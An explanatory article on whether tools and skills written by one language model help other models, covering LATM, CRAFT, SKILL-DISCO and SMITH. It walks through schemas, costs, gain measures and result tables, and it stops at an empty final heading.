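# Reusing tools written by one language model to improve other models

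## What one model can pass to another without changing its weights

A language model can write a short program or a page of instructions to a file, and a different model can later call the code or read the instructions without any change to either model's weights. This appeals to developers because they pay for the writing once and can then give the file to any number of models. Whether the file will help all of them is less obvious. A small model might call a large model's code wrongly, and a large model might do better with its own code than with a small model's.

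A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine what text the model produces from a given input. On its own, a model only takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory between calls. It cannot run programs, so the software around it, called the *harness*, runs its tool calls. The harness also gives the model its instructions, returns the results of the tool calls and decides when to stop. The agent loop is the cycle of calling the model, acting on its output and feeding back the result. A model together with its harness is an *agent*.

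Sources differ on what "harness" means. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "harness" for the part that executes and "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions, but notes that products such as Claude Code call all of it a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for measuring transfer because, as Anthropic points out, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

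A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt at a task. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence (o1, a1, o2, a2, …, oT, aT), where each o is something the agent observes, each a is an action such as a tool call, and the last action gives the answer.

### Functions, schemas and skills

An *artifact* is anything a model writes that people can store outside the weights and reuse. The model that produces it is the *writer* (also called the tool maker, extractor or source model in papers), and the model that uses it is the *consumer* (also called the tool user, target or inference model).

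The simplest artifact is a function in code, usually Python. It may calculate something or act on the outside world, such as by issuing a refund. The model receiving it also needs a *schema*, a structured description that tells it the function exists and how to call it. The schema gives the function's name, its parameters and their types, and a plain-language explanation. A function and its schema together make a *tool*. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's software inserts the schemas into the model's instructions in a syntax the model was trained on. Schemas therefore take up part of the text a model can handle at once, and users pay for them as input.

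A *skill* is a file or folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads before or during a task. The *Specification* for Agent Skills, an open format, defines a skill as a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md. This file starts with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by free-text instructions. At startup, an agent loads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). It loads the full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, when it picks the skill for a task, and opens scripts or reference documents only as needed. For example, Anthropic's Claude models could already understand PDFs, and the company's PDF skill lets them fill in forms as well.

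Some experiments do not use staged loading. Tang and colleagues put the full text of every active skill in the agent's instructions, so that the comparison does not depend on whether the agent opens the right skill.

Tools and skills differ in what the consumer model has to do. The harness (the agent program) runs a tool, so a correct function returns the right value whichever model called it. A skill is mostly prose that the consumer has to follow, perhaps over dozens of steps. The boundary is loose, since a skill can contain scripts, and Hugging Face notes that frameworks draw it in different places. The code of a harness is also an artifact that a model can write.

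### One tool, two models

The function below counts the 1 bits in a number's binary form. For 12, which is 1100 in binary, it returns 2. The function comes from *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, in which Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write tools. They include it as an example of good work in their instructions to a second model that grades tools.

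The writer gets four questions with their answers. Suppose the questions concern 5, 12, 255 and 1,000, and the answers are 2, 2, 8 and 6. From these pairs the writer has to work out a general method. It writes:

```python
def count_one_bits(n):
    return bin(n).count('1')
```

In Python, `bin` turns a number into a string of binary digits, and `count('1')` counts the ones in the string. The writer also supplies a schema, which might look like this:

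```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "count_one_bits",
  "description": "Counts the 1 bits in the binary form of a non-negative whole number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "n": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "The number in ordinary decimal form, e.g. 12"
      }
    },
    "required": ["n"]
  }
}
```

Later a different model, the consumer, has to find the number of 1 bits in 76,778,227. The harness sends it the question and the schema and keeps the Python code back. Instead of an answer, the consumer emits a call, which consists of the name `count_one_bits` and the argument `{"n": 76778227}`. The harness finds the function with that name, runs it on that argument and gets 14. It sends this result back to the consumer along with the question and the call, and the consumer writes the final answer, 14. (In binary the number is 100100100111000101011110011,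 which does have fourteen ones.)

The writer model inferred the task from a few cases, found a method that works for any non-negative whole number, including 76,778,227, which it never saw, and described the tool well enough for another model to call it. The consumer model matched the question to the tool, copied the number without its commas, and reported the result. Python did the conversion and the counting. A consumer that would make a mistake in 27 binary digits can therefore still answer correctly, provided it can fill in one field.

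A writer could satisfy its four examples with a table of four stored answers, which would be useless for a fifth number. Tam and colleagues guard against this in training. For bit counting, they draw the writer's examples from numbers up to a million and the test questions from numbers between 10 million and 100 million. The function gives wrong results for negative numbers. A consumer that has only the schema cannot see this in the code, so it relies on the word "non-negative" in the description.

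For comparison, Tam and colleagues describe several earlier systems that paste a function's code into the consumer model's prompt, and the consumer writes new code that calls the function. The consumer can inspect the function, but it has more to read and must write a working program.

### Why text crosses and weights do not

The function `count_one_bits` works for any consumer because the Python language determines what the code does, regardless of who wrote it. The schema is text, which all model families can read even though they split it into tokens differently. A script may still need a particular version of Python or internet access, and the skill format has an optional field for such requirements.

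*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that model families differ in the number and width of their layers, so their weights don't match up one to one, and adding or averaging them has no settled meaning.

Even matching grids would not be enough for averaging to work well, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing connections does not change the function the network computes. A simple network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, or 36 for two layers of three units. If the first unit responds to dates and the second to names in one network, and the order is reversed in another, averaging the networks produces two units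 that each respond half to dates and half to names, and both original abilities suffer. Averaging works much better between models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because their units tend to keep their roles.

Internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads, raise a similar problem. Models store some of them in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text again for every new word. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that one model cannot directly read another's cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) note in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* that when a conversation moves to a second model, that model normally has to read the whole history again.

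Trained converters can transfer a model's cache or the effects of its fine-tuning to a different model indirectly. Lee and colleagues train translators that convert one model's cache into another's format, as do Kvedaras and Rasymas. Chen and colleagues train a network that carries the effects of fine-tuning from one model family to another. These methods require access to the internals of both models, and someone must train the converter for those particular models. A text file requires neither, so it also works with models whose makers keep the weights private. A translated cache also carries over what a model has read in one conversation, whereas `count_one_bits` is a method that models can use on new questions.

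### The contrast with distillation

*Distillation* also moves ability from one model to another, but it changes the receiving model, because developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. It can work between families, since the student needs only the teacher's outputs and not its weights. Chen and colleagues describe it as a common way to get around the mismatch between families, though one that requires repeated queries to the teacher, a prepared data set and further training.

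As a baseline for their own method, Tam and colleagues have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write tools for 13 kinds of task, including bit counting. They then train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these tools and on conversations in which a model used them successfully. At test time, Qwen3-4B writes its own tools without GPT-4.1. Borrowing would instead mean giving GPT-4.1's bit-counting tool to Qwen3-4B and leaving its weights unchanged.

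A developer can inspect, correct or delete a borrowed tool, and deleting it returns the model that used it to its original state. Distillation changes the student's weights, so there is no separate file to delete. It may also achieve more, because a student that has learned to write tools can attempt new tasks, while a borrowed bit counter can only count bits. One experiment can use both methods. The model that writes the tool may first be specially trained, including by distillation, but handing the tool to another model still changes no weights.

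### Two measures of whether borrowing helps

"The borrowed tool helped" can mean two things. Let P(c, a) be the score of consumer c with artifact a on a fixed set of tasks. Then:

- gain over nothing = P(c, borrowed) − P(c, none)
- gain over its own = P(c, borrowed) − P(c, self-written)

A hypothetical model scores 55 with a tool it wrote itself, 50 with a tool borrowed from another model, and 40 with neither. The borrowed tool raises its score by 10 points over having no tool, but the score is still 5 points lower than with its own tool. One author could truthfully report that borrowing helped this model, and another that the model would have done better with its own tool.

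The two measures always differ by the amount that the consumer's own artifact adds, which here is 55 − 40 = 15 points. Calculating one measure from the other requires knowing that amount.

The signs can also be reversed. Suppose a weaker consumer scores 40 with no tool, 30 with a clumsy tool of its own and 35 with a borrowed one. Its gain over its own tool is +5, but its gain over nothing is −5, so it does better with no tool than with the borrowed one. A negative gain over nothing is called *negative transfer*.

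The gain over having no artifact is the relevant measure when deciding whether to install one that already exists. If the consumer model could as easily write its own, the relevant measure is the gain over that artifact, though a small loss might be acceptable if writing one is slow or expensive. Tang and colleagues measure both gains by testing models with no skill, with their own skill and with another model's skill. An experiment that leaves out either the no-skill or the own-skill score can measure only one of them.

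The scores also have to come from the same tasks in the same harness. Even then, a small difference like the −5 in the first example could easily be due to chance, because a score near 50 on a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

### How writer and consumer can differ

The writer and consumer can differ in size, usually measured by the number of weights. In *upward transfer*, the consumer of an artifact is larger or stronger than its writer, and in *downward transfer* it is smaller or weaker. The two models can also come from different families, where a family is a line of models from one maker, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. They can also differ in training, since writing tools and using them are separate abilities and a model may have been trained in one, both or neither. Tam and colleagues train a single model on both together.

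In practice, models often differ in several of these ways at once. If a large model with no special training in tool writing scores higher when it uses tools from a small model that has had such training, the gain could come entirely from the training rather than the difference in size. To isolate the effect of the writer's size, an experimenter would need to give the same consumer tools written by large and small models from one family with the same training. Comparing tools that one model wrote before and after training is the natural way to isolate the effect of training.

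## Tools written by a large model for a smaller one

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve many problems that the company's GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but each call cost more than 15 times as much. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing the work between the two models. In their method, LATM, GPT-4 writes one Python function for each kind of problem, and GPT-3.5 Turbo uses that function to answer questions of that kind.

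### Propose, verify, wrap

The large model receives three of six solved questions of one kind and writes a general function that should solve all six. If the function crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times.

The writer then writes a test for each of the other three questions. Each test is a few lines of code that turn the question into arguments, call the function and compare the result with the known answer. When a test fails, the writer may correct the test but not the function, so this step mostly yields good examples of how to call the function. Cai and colleagues saw the writer use an error message to fix a mistake only twice in 60 attempts at writing a tool.

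Finally, the writer combines the function's code and the three worked calls into a single text, the wrapped tool. The consumer gets this text with each new question. The consumer has no schema, so it learns how to call the function from the examples.

One of the tasks gives clues about the order of five objects. GPT-4's function takes a list of objects and a list of conditions, goes through the 120 possible orders, and returns the first that meets every condition. In a sample question, the gray book is to the right of the orange one, the green book is second from the right, and the brown book is between the white and orange ones. The smaller model has to turn each clue into code, such as `order.index("gray") > order.index("orange")`. The function then returns the order white, brown, orange, green, gray.

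### A cache of functions

In practice, questions of different kinds arrive mixed together, so Cai and colleagues added a third model, the *dispatcher*, which can also be cheap. It keeps a list of the existing functions with their descriptions. For each new question, it either selects a function for the consumer to use or signals that none fits. If none fits, a strong model or a person answers the question, and the system saves it until there are enough similar questions to write a new tool.

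Ordinary caches for language models store answers and reuse them when someone asks nearly the same question again, so they don't help with scheduling, where each request involves different people and times. A stored function that finds a shared free slot works for all of these requests.

As dispatcher, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the right function for about 95% of questions and correctly decided whether a new tool was needed about 96% of the time. The tasks in this test had little in common, though, and telling bracket puzzles from meeting requests is easier than choosing between two functions that both search a table.

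### Write once, use many times

Let c be the price of a call to the cheap model and C the price of a call to the expensive one. Answering n questions with the expensive model costs nC. If the expensive model instead writes a tool in k calls and the cheap model uses it to answer the questions, the total cost is kC + nc.

Writing a tool takes at least three calls, one for each step. With C = 15c, k = 3 and n = 240, using the expensive model alone costs 240 × 15 = 3,600c. The divided system costs 3 × 15 + 240 = 285c, about a thirteenth as much. It becomes cheaper at the fourth question, and the saving approaches a factor of 15 as n grows. Failed attempts raise k, but with nine expensive calls the total would still be only 375c.

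This treats all calls to one model as equally expensive, but providers charge by the token, and the wrapped tool makes every prompt longer. A more important condition is that the questions have to repeat. *Who Plans, Who Edits?* (2026) describes a case where they don't. A strong model plans repairs to analog chip layouts, and a cheap model makes the edits. The cheap models became usable editors, but each repair needed a new plan. On every task, the cheapest way to get a verified repair was to use a mid-priced model alone.

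### Results on six tasks

Cai and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, with 240 questions for each. The tasks were ordering objects, tracking objects through a series of swaps, closing open brackets, sorting words, finding a number from its remainders, and finding a meeting time. Without a tool, the models reasoned in words or answered directly after seeing examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the averages are simple means of the six rows.

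| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tool | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4's tool | GPT-4, no tool | GPT-4, its own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking swaps | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Scheduling | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |
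| Average | 37.8 | 95.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 |

With tools written by a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores an average of 57 points higher than it does without tools. It then nearly matches GPT-4 using the same tools and far exceeds GPT-4 without them. Some of this gain comes from being able to run code, because the models without tools had to do every calculation in words. A fairer baseline would have let GPT-3.5 Turbo write a new program for each question.

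On two of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better with GPT-4's functions than with samples of GPT-4's written reasoning. Its accuracy with the functions was 79.7% on ordering objects and 99.6% on tracking swaps, compared with 36.8% and 63.2% with the reasoning samples. With reasoning samples written by people, its accuracy on ordering objects was 66.4%.

### Which models could write, and which could use

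The experiment didn't test GPT-3.5 Turbo with tools of its own, so it is unknown how much more GPT-4's tools help it than its own would. A separate test of tool writing gives a partial answer. Each model made five attempts to write a tool for each task. Both succeeded every time on brackets, sorting and remainders. GPT-4 also succeeded three times on ordering objects, four times on tracking swaps and three times on scheduling, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all 15 attempts on those tasks. Its functions were mostly too narrow and worked only on the questions it had seen.

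Cai and colleagues remarked that a light model is good enough to write the tools for easy tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 72 points on brackets, 39 on sorting and 100 on remainders with GPT-4's functions, but it could write working functions for all three tasks itself and might have gained about as much from those. The case for borrowing from GPT-4 therefore depends on the other three tasks. Tam and colleagues later studied what a light writer can do after special training, using their 4-billion-weight model.

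Weaker models did much worse with the same tools written by GPT-4, though the gap varied by task. The cheapest model tested, ada from OpenAI's older GPT-3 series, scored 66.0% on remainder problems, while davinci, the most expensive in that series, scored 99.6%. On sorting words, davinci scored 26.6% and ada 0.9%. On ordering objects, they scored 11.6% and 3.0%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so many of their calls probably failed to produce any answer.

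Every consumer model used the same functions, so the difference has to come from the calls the models wrote. A remainder problem requires copying a few numbers into three fields. Sorting requires copying a dozen or more words without dropping one, and ordering objects requires translating English clues into code. Since these weaker models had no score without tools, the test measures how well they could use a tool but not how much it helped them.

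### From one tool to a library

LATM writes one function per task, which works when every question has the same form. *CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on more varied questions. On word problems about tables, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.6% when it wrote its own program for each question, and 9.3% when it had to use a single tool from GPT-4. On competition algebra, its score fell from 58.2% to 30.3%.

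One method has GPT-4 solve a variety of problems in code and keeps only the solutions that give the right answer. GPT-4 then generalizes each solution, for example by replacing a fixed column name with a parameter, and checks that the general version still solves the original problem. After duplicates are removed, 181 to 525 tools remain, depending on the type of task. Building all the toolsets cost about $2,500.

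To find a tool in such a large library, the smaller model first writes the name and description of a function that would help. The system searches the stored tools using the name, the description and the question, and offers up to three tools that appear in more than one search. With this library, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 88.4% on tables and 68.1% on algebra. These scores are 8 and 10 points higher than when it wrote programs without the library, which is a much stricter baseline than reasoning in words.

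On questions about images, the tools improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results by 10 to 18 points and those of GPT-4, which had written the tools, by only 2 to 4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 benefits little because the tools contain knowledge it already had.

*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) describes a method for keeping the toolbox small. For each question, a model writes several programs that use existing functions, several that add a new function and several that do neither. The system picks the answer that most of the programs agree on, and from time to time deletes functions that the model rarely uses. The method needs no training set, only two solved examples in each prompt. On three data sets, its toolboxes held 8 to 38 functions, compared with 181 to 525 in CRAFT's.

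TroVE also scored slightly higher than CRAFT on two of the three, but the comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues ran TroVE with GPT-4 and copied CRAFT's scores, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In TroVE, one model both writes and uses the functions, so its results are not evidence about transfer. They do show that an open model with 7 billion weights could write functions that improved its own performance.

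*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) later applied this approach to websites. GPT-4o explored each site for 160 rounds, practising small jobs such as filling in a search form and turning successful attempts into Python functions that operate the browser. With these functions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on sites modelled on real ones, while GPT-4o improved from 22.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4o-mini gained fewer points but improved more in proportion, and it still scored well below GPT-4o without the functions. In *AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025), a teacher agent similarly writes modules in a standard format for connecting tools, and agents built on small models use them without training.

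### One library, six consumers

The broadest test of this arrangement is *SKILL-DISCO* (June 2026). Guo, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write a library of functions from successful trajectories, then gave the library unchanged to six models, including GPT-4o. They refer to the functions as skills, but a model calls them like any other tool.

GPT-4o first rewrites each successful trajectory as a program with loops and conditions. It cuts the programs into parts that each achieve one subgoal, and groups the parts that share a structure, even if they involve different objects. For each common group it writes a description and a Python function, and the system keeps the function only if it works on further tasks. For example, one function visits a list of places, opens whatever is closed and stops when it finds the target object. A single call can replace dozens of separate steps.

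The tests used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 406 from WebArena. The library had 5 functions for ALFWorld and 20 for WebArena. The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved without and with the library.

| Consumer | ALFWorld | Gain in points | WebArena | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2 → 91.0 | 29.8 | 10.1 → 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 → 98.5 | 44.0 | 21.2 → 23.9 | 2.7 |
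| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 → 94.8 | 23.2 | 18.0 → 18.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8 → 98.5 | 6.7 | 32.5 → 33.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0 → 98.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 → 37.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o (the writer) | 96.3 → 99.3 | 3.0 | 23.9 → 29.1 | 5.2 |

The percentages that Guo and colleagues print beside their scores are relative changes. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, "+80.8%" is a rise from 54.5 to 98.5, or 44 points. For Qwen3.5-4B on WebArena, "+85.3%" is a rise of less than 9 points.

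The paper also stresses that Qwen3.5-9B surpassed GPT-4o, the model that wrote the library, solving 132 tasks (98.5%) to GPT-4o's 129 (96.3%). But only Qwen3.5-9B used the library in that comparison, and GPT-4o solved 133 tasks with it. Qwen3.5-9B's improvement is more impressive, since it solved only 73 tasks without the library. With the library, it cost about 0.04 cents per task, compared with 1.1 cents for GPT-4o without it, excluding the cost of writing the library.

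The results on WebArena were less encouraging. No model got worse, but GPT-4o-mini did not improve, and the gains of one to three points for other models could be due to chance. When GPT-4o called the functions, 21.5% of its calls ended in an error on WebArena and none did on ALFWorld, a simpler environment that accepts a fixed set of commands.

All the gains in the table are relative to using no library. The experiment didn't test any of the five borrowing models with a library of its own, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3.5-9B needed GPT-4o's functions in particular or could have improved as much with others.

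### What the consumer still has to do

Tools written by a large model should help a smaller one, because writing a tool requires finding a general method, while using it may only require copying a few values, as with the bit counter. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to write a scheduling function in five attempts, but it answered every scheduling question correctly when given GPT-4's function. Guo and colleagues add that their method learns only from successful trajectories, so a model that rarely succeeds has little material for writing tools.

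Weaker models also have more room to improve. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o could gain at most 3.7 points and Qwen3.5-9B at most 45.5, so the difference in their gains is weak evidence about the library. Very weak models may still be unable to benefit. *SEAR* (2026), which tests robot-control agents with libraries of code and notes from earlier tasks, reports that a library helps most when the model succeeds 30% to 80% of the time without it. Even in that range, GPT-5.6-sol fell from 46.9% to 42.4% with a library on one benchmark.

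A model using a library must still choose the right function and fill in its arguments. Zheng and colleagues found that most failures to use their website functions were errors in one of these two steps. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, the model overlooked a function for searching recipes by type. In another case, it chose the right function to search for cookies without nuts but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned no results, whereas "chocolate chip without nuts" would have worked.

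Choosing the right function gets harder for a model as the number of functions grows. When Guo and colleagues left out the grouping step, GPT-4o wrote 43 overlapping functions for ALFWorld instead of 5. It scored 53.0% with those 43 functions, compared with 96.3% with no functions at all.

Strong models also make mistakes with function arguments. In the 2023 bracket task, GPT-4 sometimes closed a few of the brackets itself before passing the text to a function it had written, which then gave a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 92.2% with the same function, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4.

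A developer can reduce such errors by fitting the artifact to the model that will use it. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) tests libraries of written skills with three models on three benchmarks. In all 18 cases where a model used a library trained for another model, it scored 3 to 50 points higher than with no library. Each model always scored highest with the library trained for it.

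## Tools written by a small model for a larger one

Tam and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a small model's tools can help a larger one. They used a method called SMITH (Schema-grounded Multi-task Iterative Tool Honing) to train Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, to write and use tools. They then gave its tools to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights and had no such training. The larger model scored 76.6% on average with the smaller model's tools and 70.2% with tools it had written itself.

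### How SMITH trains the writer

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a numerical score called a *reward*, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike distillation, this doesn't require a teacher whose answers the model imitates. SMITH uses eight attempts at each prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Training makes an attempt with a reward of 1.2 more likely if the group averaged 0.8, and less likely if the group averaged 1.5.

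Half of the training consists of *build tasks*. The model sees four questions of one kind with their answers, and writes a Python function and a schema. A second model, the tester, tries to answer up to 16 hidden questions of the same kind by calling this function. The tester sees the schema but not the code. It starts as a copy of the original Qwen3-4B, and every five updates the training program replaces it with a copy of the current model.

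The other half are *use tasks*. The model receives one question and up to three tool schemas. One is for a suitable tool, and any others are for tools that do something else. The model has five turns to call the right tool and give an answer. The tools come from a pool of up to 20 for each kind of question. A new tool enters the pool if the tester answered at least one hidden question with it. If the pool is full, the new tool replaces the lowest-scoring one.

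The training questions came from Reasoning-Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles with checkable answers. Tam and colleagues used 13 kinds of puzzle, including polynomial equations, Caesar ciphers and the Tower of Hanoi. Training took 60 updates, and each run lasted 36 to 72 hours on one workstation graphics card.

For a build task with K hidden questions, the tester's results give the reward

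r_eval = (questions answered correctly through the tool) / K

An answer counts only if the tester reached it with a successful tool call. Otherwise the writer could earn credit for questions that the tester worked out by itself. A format reward, r_fmt, is 0.5 if the response contains exactly one block of code and one schema with matching function names and parameters, and 0 otherwise. The training reward is the sum of r_fmt and r_eval.

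A language model acting as a judge also reads the tool and gives it a quality score s between 0 and 1. The judge reward is

- −0.5 if the code has a syntax error
- 0.5s if the code and the schema disagree about the function's name or parameters
- s in all other cases

After an early training run collapsed, Tam and colleagues changed the judge reward to 0 for schemas that name a function missing from the code.

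Suppose a tool has the right format, and the tester answers 12 of 16 questions with it. The tool earns 0.5 for format and 0.75 for results, a total of 1.25. The judge gives it a further score, say 0.8. Training keeps the 1.25 and the 0.8 separate to distinguish tidy tools that give wrong answers from untidy ones that give right answers.

In a use task, a wrong final answer earns nothing and a right one earns up to 2 points, reduced by the number of turns. If n is the number of turns and p = n/5, the reward for a right answer is 2η, where

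- η = 1 − 0.6p when p is at most 0.5
- η = 0.7(2 − 2p)², but never less than 0.3, when p is larger

A right answer is therefore worth 1.76 after one turn, 1.52 after two, 0.90 after three, and 0.60 after four or five.

### Easy examples and hard tests

As with the bit counter, the four examples in a build task are easy and the hidden questions are much harder.

| Kind of question | Examples the writer sees | Hidden questions |
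|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 2–3 terms, degree 1–2 | 5–6 terms, degree 3–5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 2 numbers up to 500 | 3–4 numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks, 7 moves | 5 disks, 31 moves |
| Caesar cipher | 3–10 words, shift of 1–10 | 12–20 words, shift of 15–25 |

A tool that uses the quadratic formula can solve all the easy polynomial equations. If the hidden questions were equally easy, the tool would get full marks and training would reinforce it, even though it fails on fifth-degree equations. Similarly, a function with two parameters, `a` and `b`, can find the greatest common divisor of every pair in the examples but cannot accept a third number.

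Narrow functions like these were also GPT-3.5 Turbo's main problem in the LATM experiments. The instructions for SMITH's judge warn against them, giving the example of a neat, well-documented quadratic solver that deserves only 1 out of 5 because the question it was meant for involves a degree-five equation.

However, the same 13 kinds of question come up throughout training, so the model may also learn solutions specific to them. After many attempts at polynomial equations, it could learn to write a general solver whenever it sees such an equation, even if it hasn't become better at generalizing from examples. Scores on kinds of question absent from training are therefore better evidence of a general ability to write tools.

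### The 30B model with borrowed tools

Tam and colleagues compared the two sets of tools on 25 tasks: the 13 from training, 10 other kinds of Reasoning-Gym puzzle (such as calendar arithmetic and syllogisms), and two benchmarks of a different sort.

Tam and colleagues made TabMWP-Hard, a set of word problems about large tables, by adding rows and columns to an existing benchmark. They expanded one table of five donors to 308 rows, placing "Ev" and "Elliot" near "Eve" and "Eli" to cause confusion. GQA consists of questions about photographs. Because the Qwen models in the experiment read only text, their GQA tools had to combine three ready-made functions for finding objects, cropping images and answering simple questions about images.

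The last column below shows how much each group adds to the overall gain when all 25 tasks count equally.

| Tasks | 30B model, own tools | 30B model, 4B model's tools | Gain over its own | Share of overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 training tasks | 78.1 | 84.6 | 6.5 | 53% |
| 10 held-out tasks | 71.9 | 74.5 | 2.6 | 16% |
| TabMWP-Hard | 0.7 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 24% |
| GQA | 20.2 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 6% |
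| All 25 | 70.2 | 76.6 | 6.3 | 100% |

The larger model's overall score is (13 × 84.6 + 10 × 74.5 + 38.8 + 30.2) / 25 = 76.6 with borrowed tools and, by the same calculation, 70.2 with its own. Before dividing by 25, the two totals differ by 158.6 points. The 13 training tasks contribute 13 × 6.5 = 84.5 of these, so about 53% of the gain comes from kinds of question that the small model had been trained on and the larger one had not.

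Another quarter comes from TabMWP-Hard. The writer produces one tool for the whole benchmark, and if that tool doesn't work, every question scores zero. The 30B model's 0.7% may therefore reflect a single bad function. Size is unlikely to be the reason, because the untrained 4B model scored 19.7% on the same benchmark with its own tool.

The GQA result is also uncertain, because Tam and colleagues report two scores for the 30B model with its own tool, 20.2 in one table and 29.8 in another. With the higher score, the borrowed tool's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 0.4.

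This leaves the 10 held-out puzzles, where the gain was 2.6 points. Each puzzle again depends on one tool, so a 26-point difference on a single puzzle could produce the whole gain. Tam and colleagues report no margin of error for this comparison, but when they repeatedly evaluated the trained 4B model with its own tools, its held-out average had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

The trained 4B model also scored higher with its own tools than the 30B model did with them on all four sets of tasks. It scored 85.2 on the training tasks, 40.4 on TabMWP-Hard, 42.6 on GQA and about 78 on the held-out puzzles, counting each puzzle equally. A developer who had trained the small model could therefore have used it to answer these questions as well as to write the tools.

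One likely reason is that SMITH trains the model to use tools as well as write them. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models call functions specified by others, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 45.1 to 48.6.

The design of the tools may also leave a strong consumer little to do. The training instructions in the appendix require every function to be called `solve` and to take one parameter, the text of the question. A consumer would then only have to copy the question, and the Python code would solve it. But the same instructions also ask for separate parameters with specific types, and several of the paper's examples, including the bit counter, have them. It's therefore unclear what the final tools looked like.

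### How much larger the consumer is

The consumer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has more weights than the 4B model but does slightly less computation per token. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. According to the technical report by Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, each mixture-of-experts layer contains 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 8 of them per token. Qwen describes the 2507 version as having 30.5 billion weights and using 3.3 billion per token, whereas the 4B model uses all of its weights.

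Qwen also reports that, before fine-tuning, its mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as ordinary models with five times as many active weights. By that rule, the consumer is comparable to an ordinary model with about 16 billion weights. It is still stronger than the model that wrote the tools, but by a factor closer to four than to eight.

Both models also come from the same family and learned from the same general training data. Qwen trained the smaller models in the family partly by distillation from the larger ones. The upward test therefore doesn't show whether a small model's tools would suit a large model from another developer.

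### The same writer and a 350M model

For downward transfer, Tam and colleagues did give the tools to a model from a different family, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M, which has 350 million weights. The table shows its scores with tools from several writers.

| Writer of the tools | 13 training tasks | 10 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 36.8 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 10.4 | 41.5 |
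| Qwen3-4B, trained with SMITH | 38.9 | 42.9 |

The 350M model scored 31 points higher on the held-out tasks with the trained 4B model's tools than with no tools. It did about as well with the untrained 30B model's tools, and the 1.4-point difference is too small to matter.

The results on the training tasks are harder to interpret. Tam and colleagues give the score with the trained writer's tools as 21.1 in their text but 38.9 in their table. SMITH raised the score by only 2 points if 38.9 is correct, and lowered it by 16 if 21.1 is correct. The 350M model also scored lower with the 30B model's tools than with no tools, although the 30B model scored 78.1 with its own tools on the same 13 tasks. The 350M model probably couldn't call those tools properly.

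On the other two benchmarks, the 350M model was too weak to benefit from a better tool writer. It scored about 4% on TabMWP-Hard whichever model wrote the tools, and 0.1% on GQA with or without tools.

The upward and downward experiments use different baselines. For the 350M model, Tam and colleagues report a gain over using no tools, but no score with tools it wrote itself. For the 30B model, they report a gain over using its own tools, but no score without tools. The gains of 31 and 6 points therefore can't show which model benefited more.

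### Training or size

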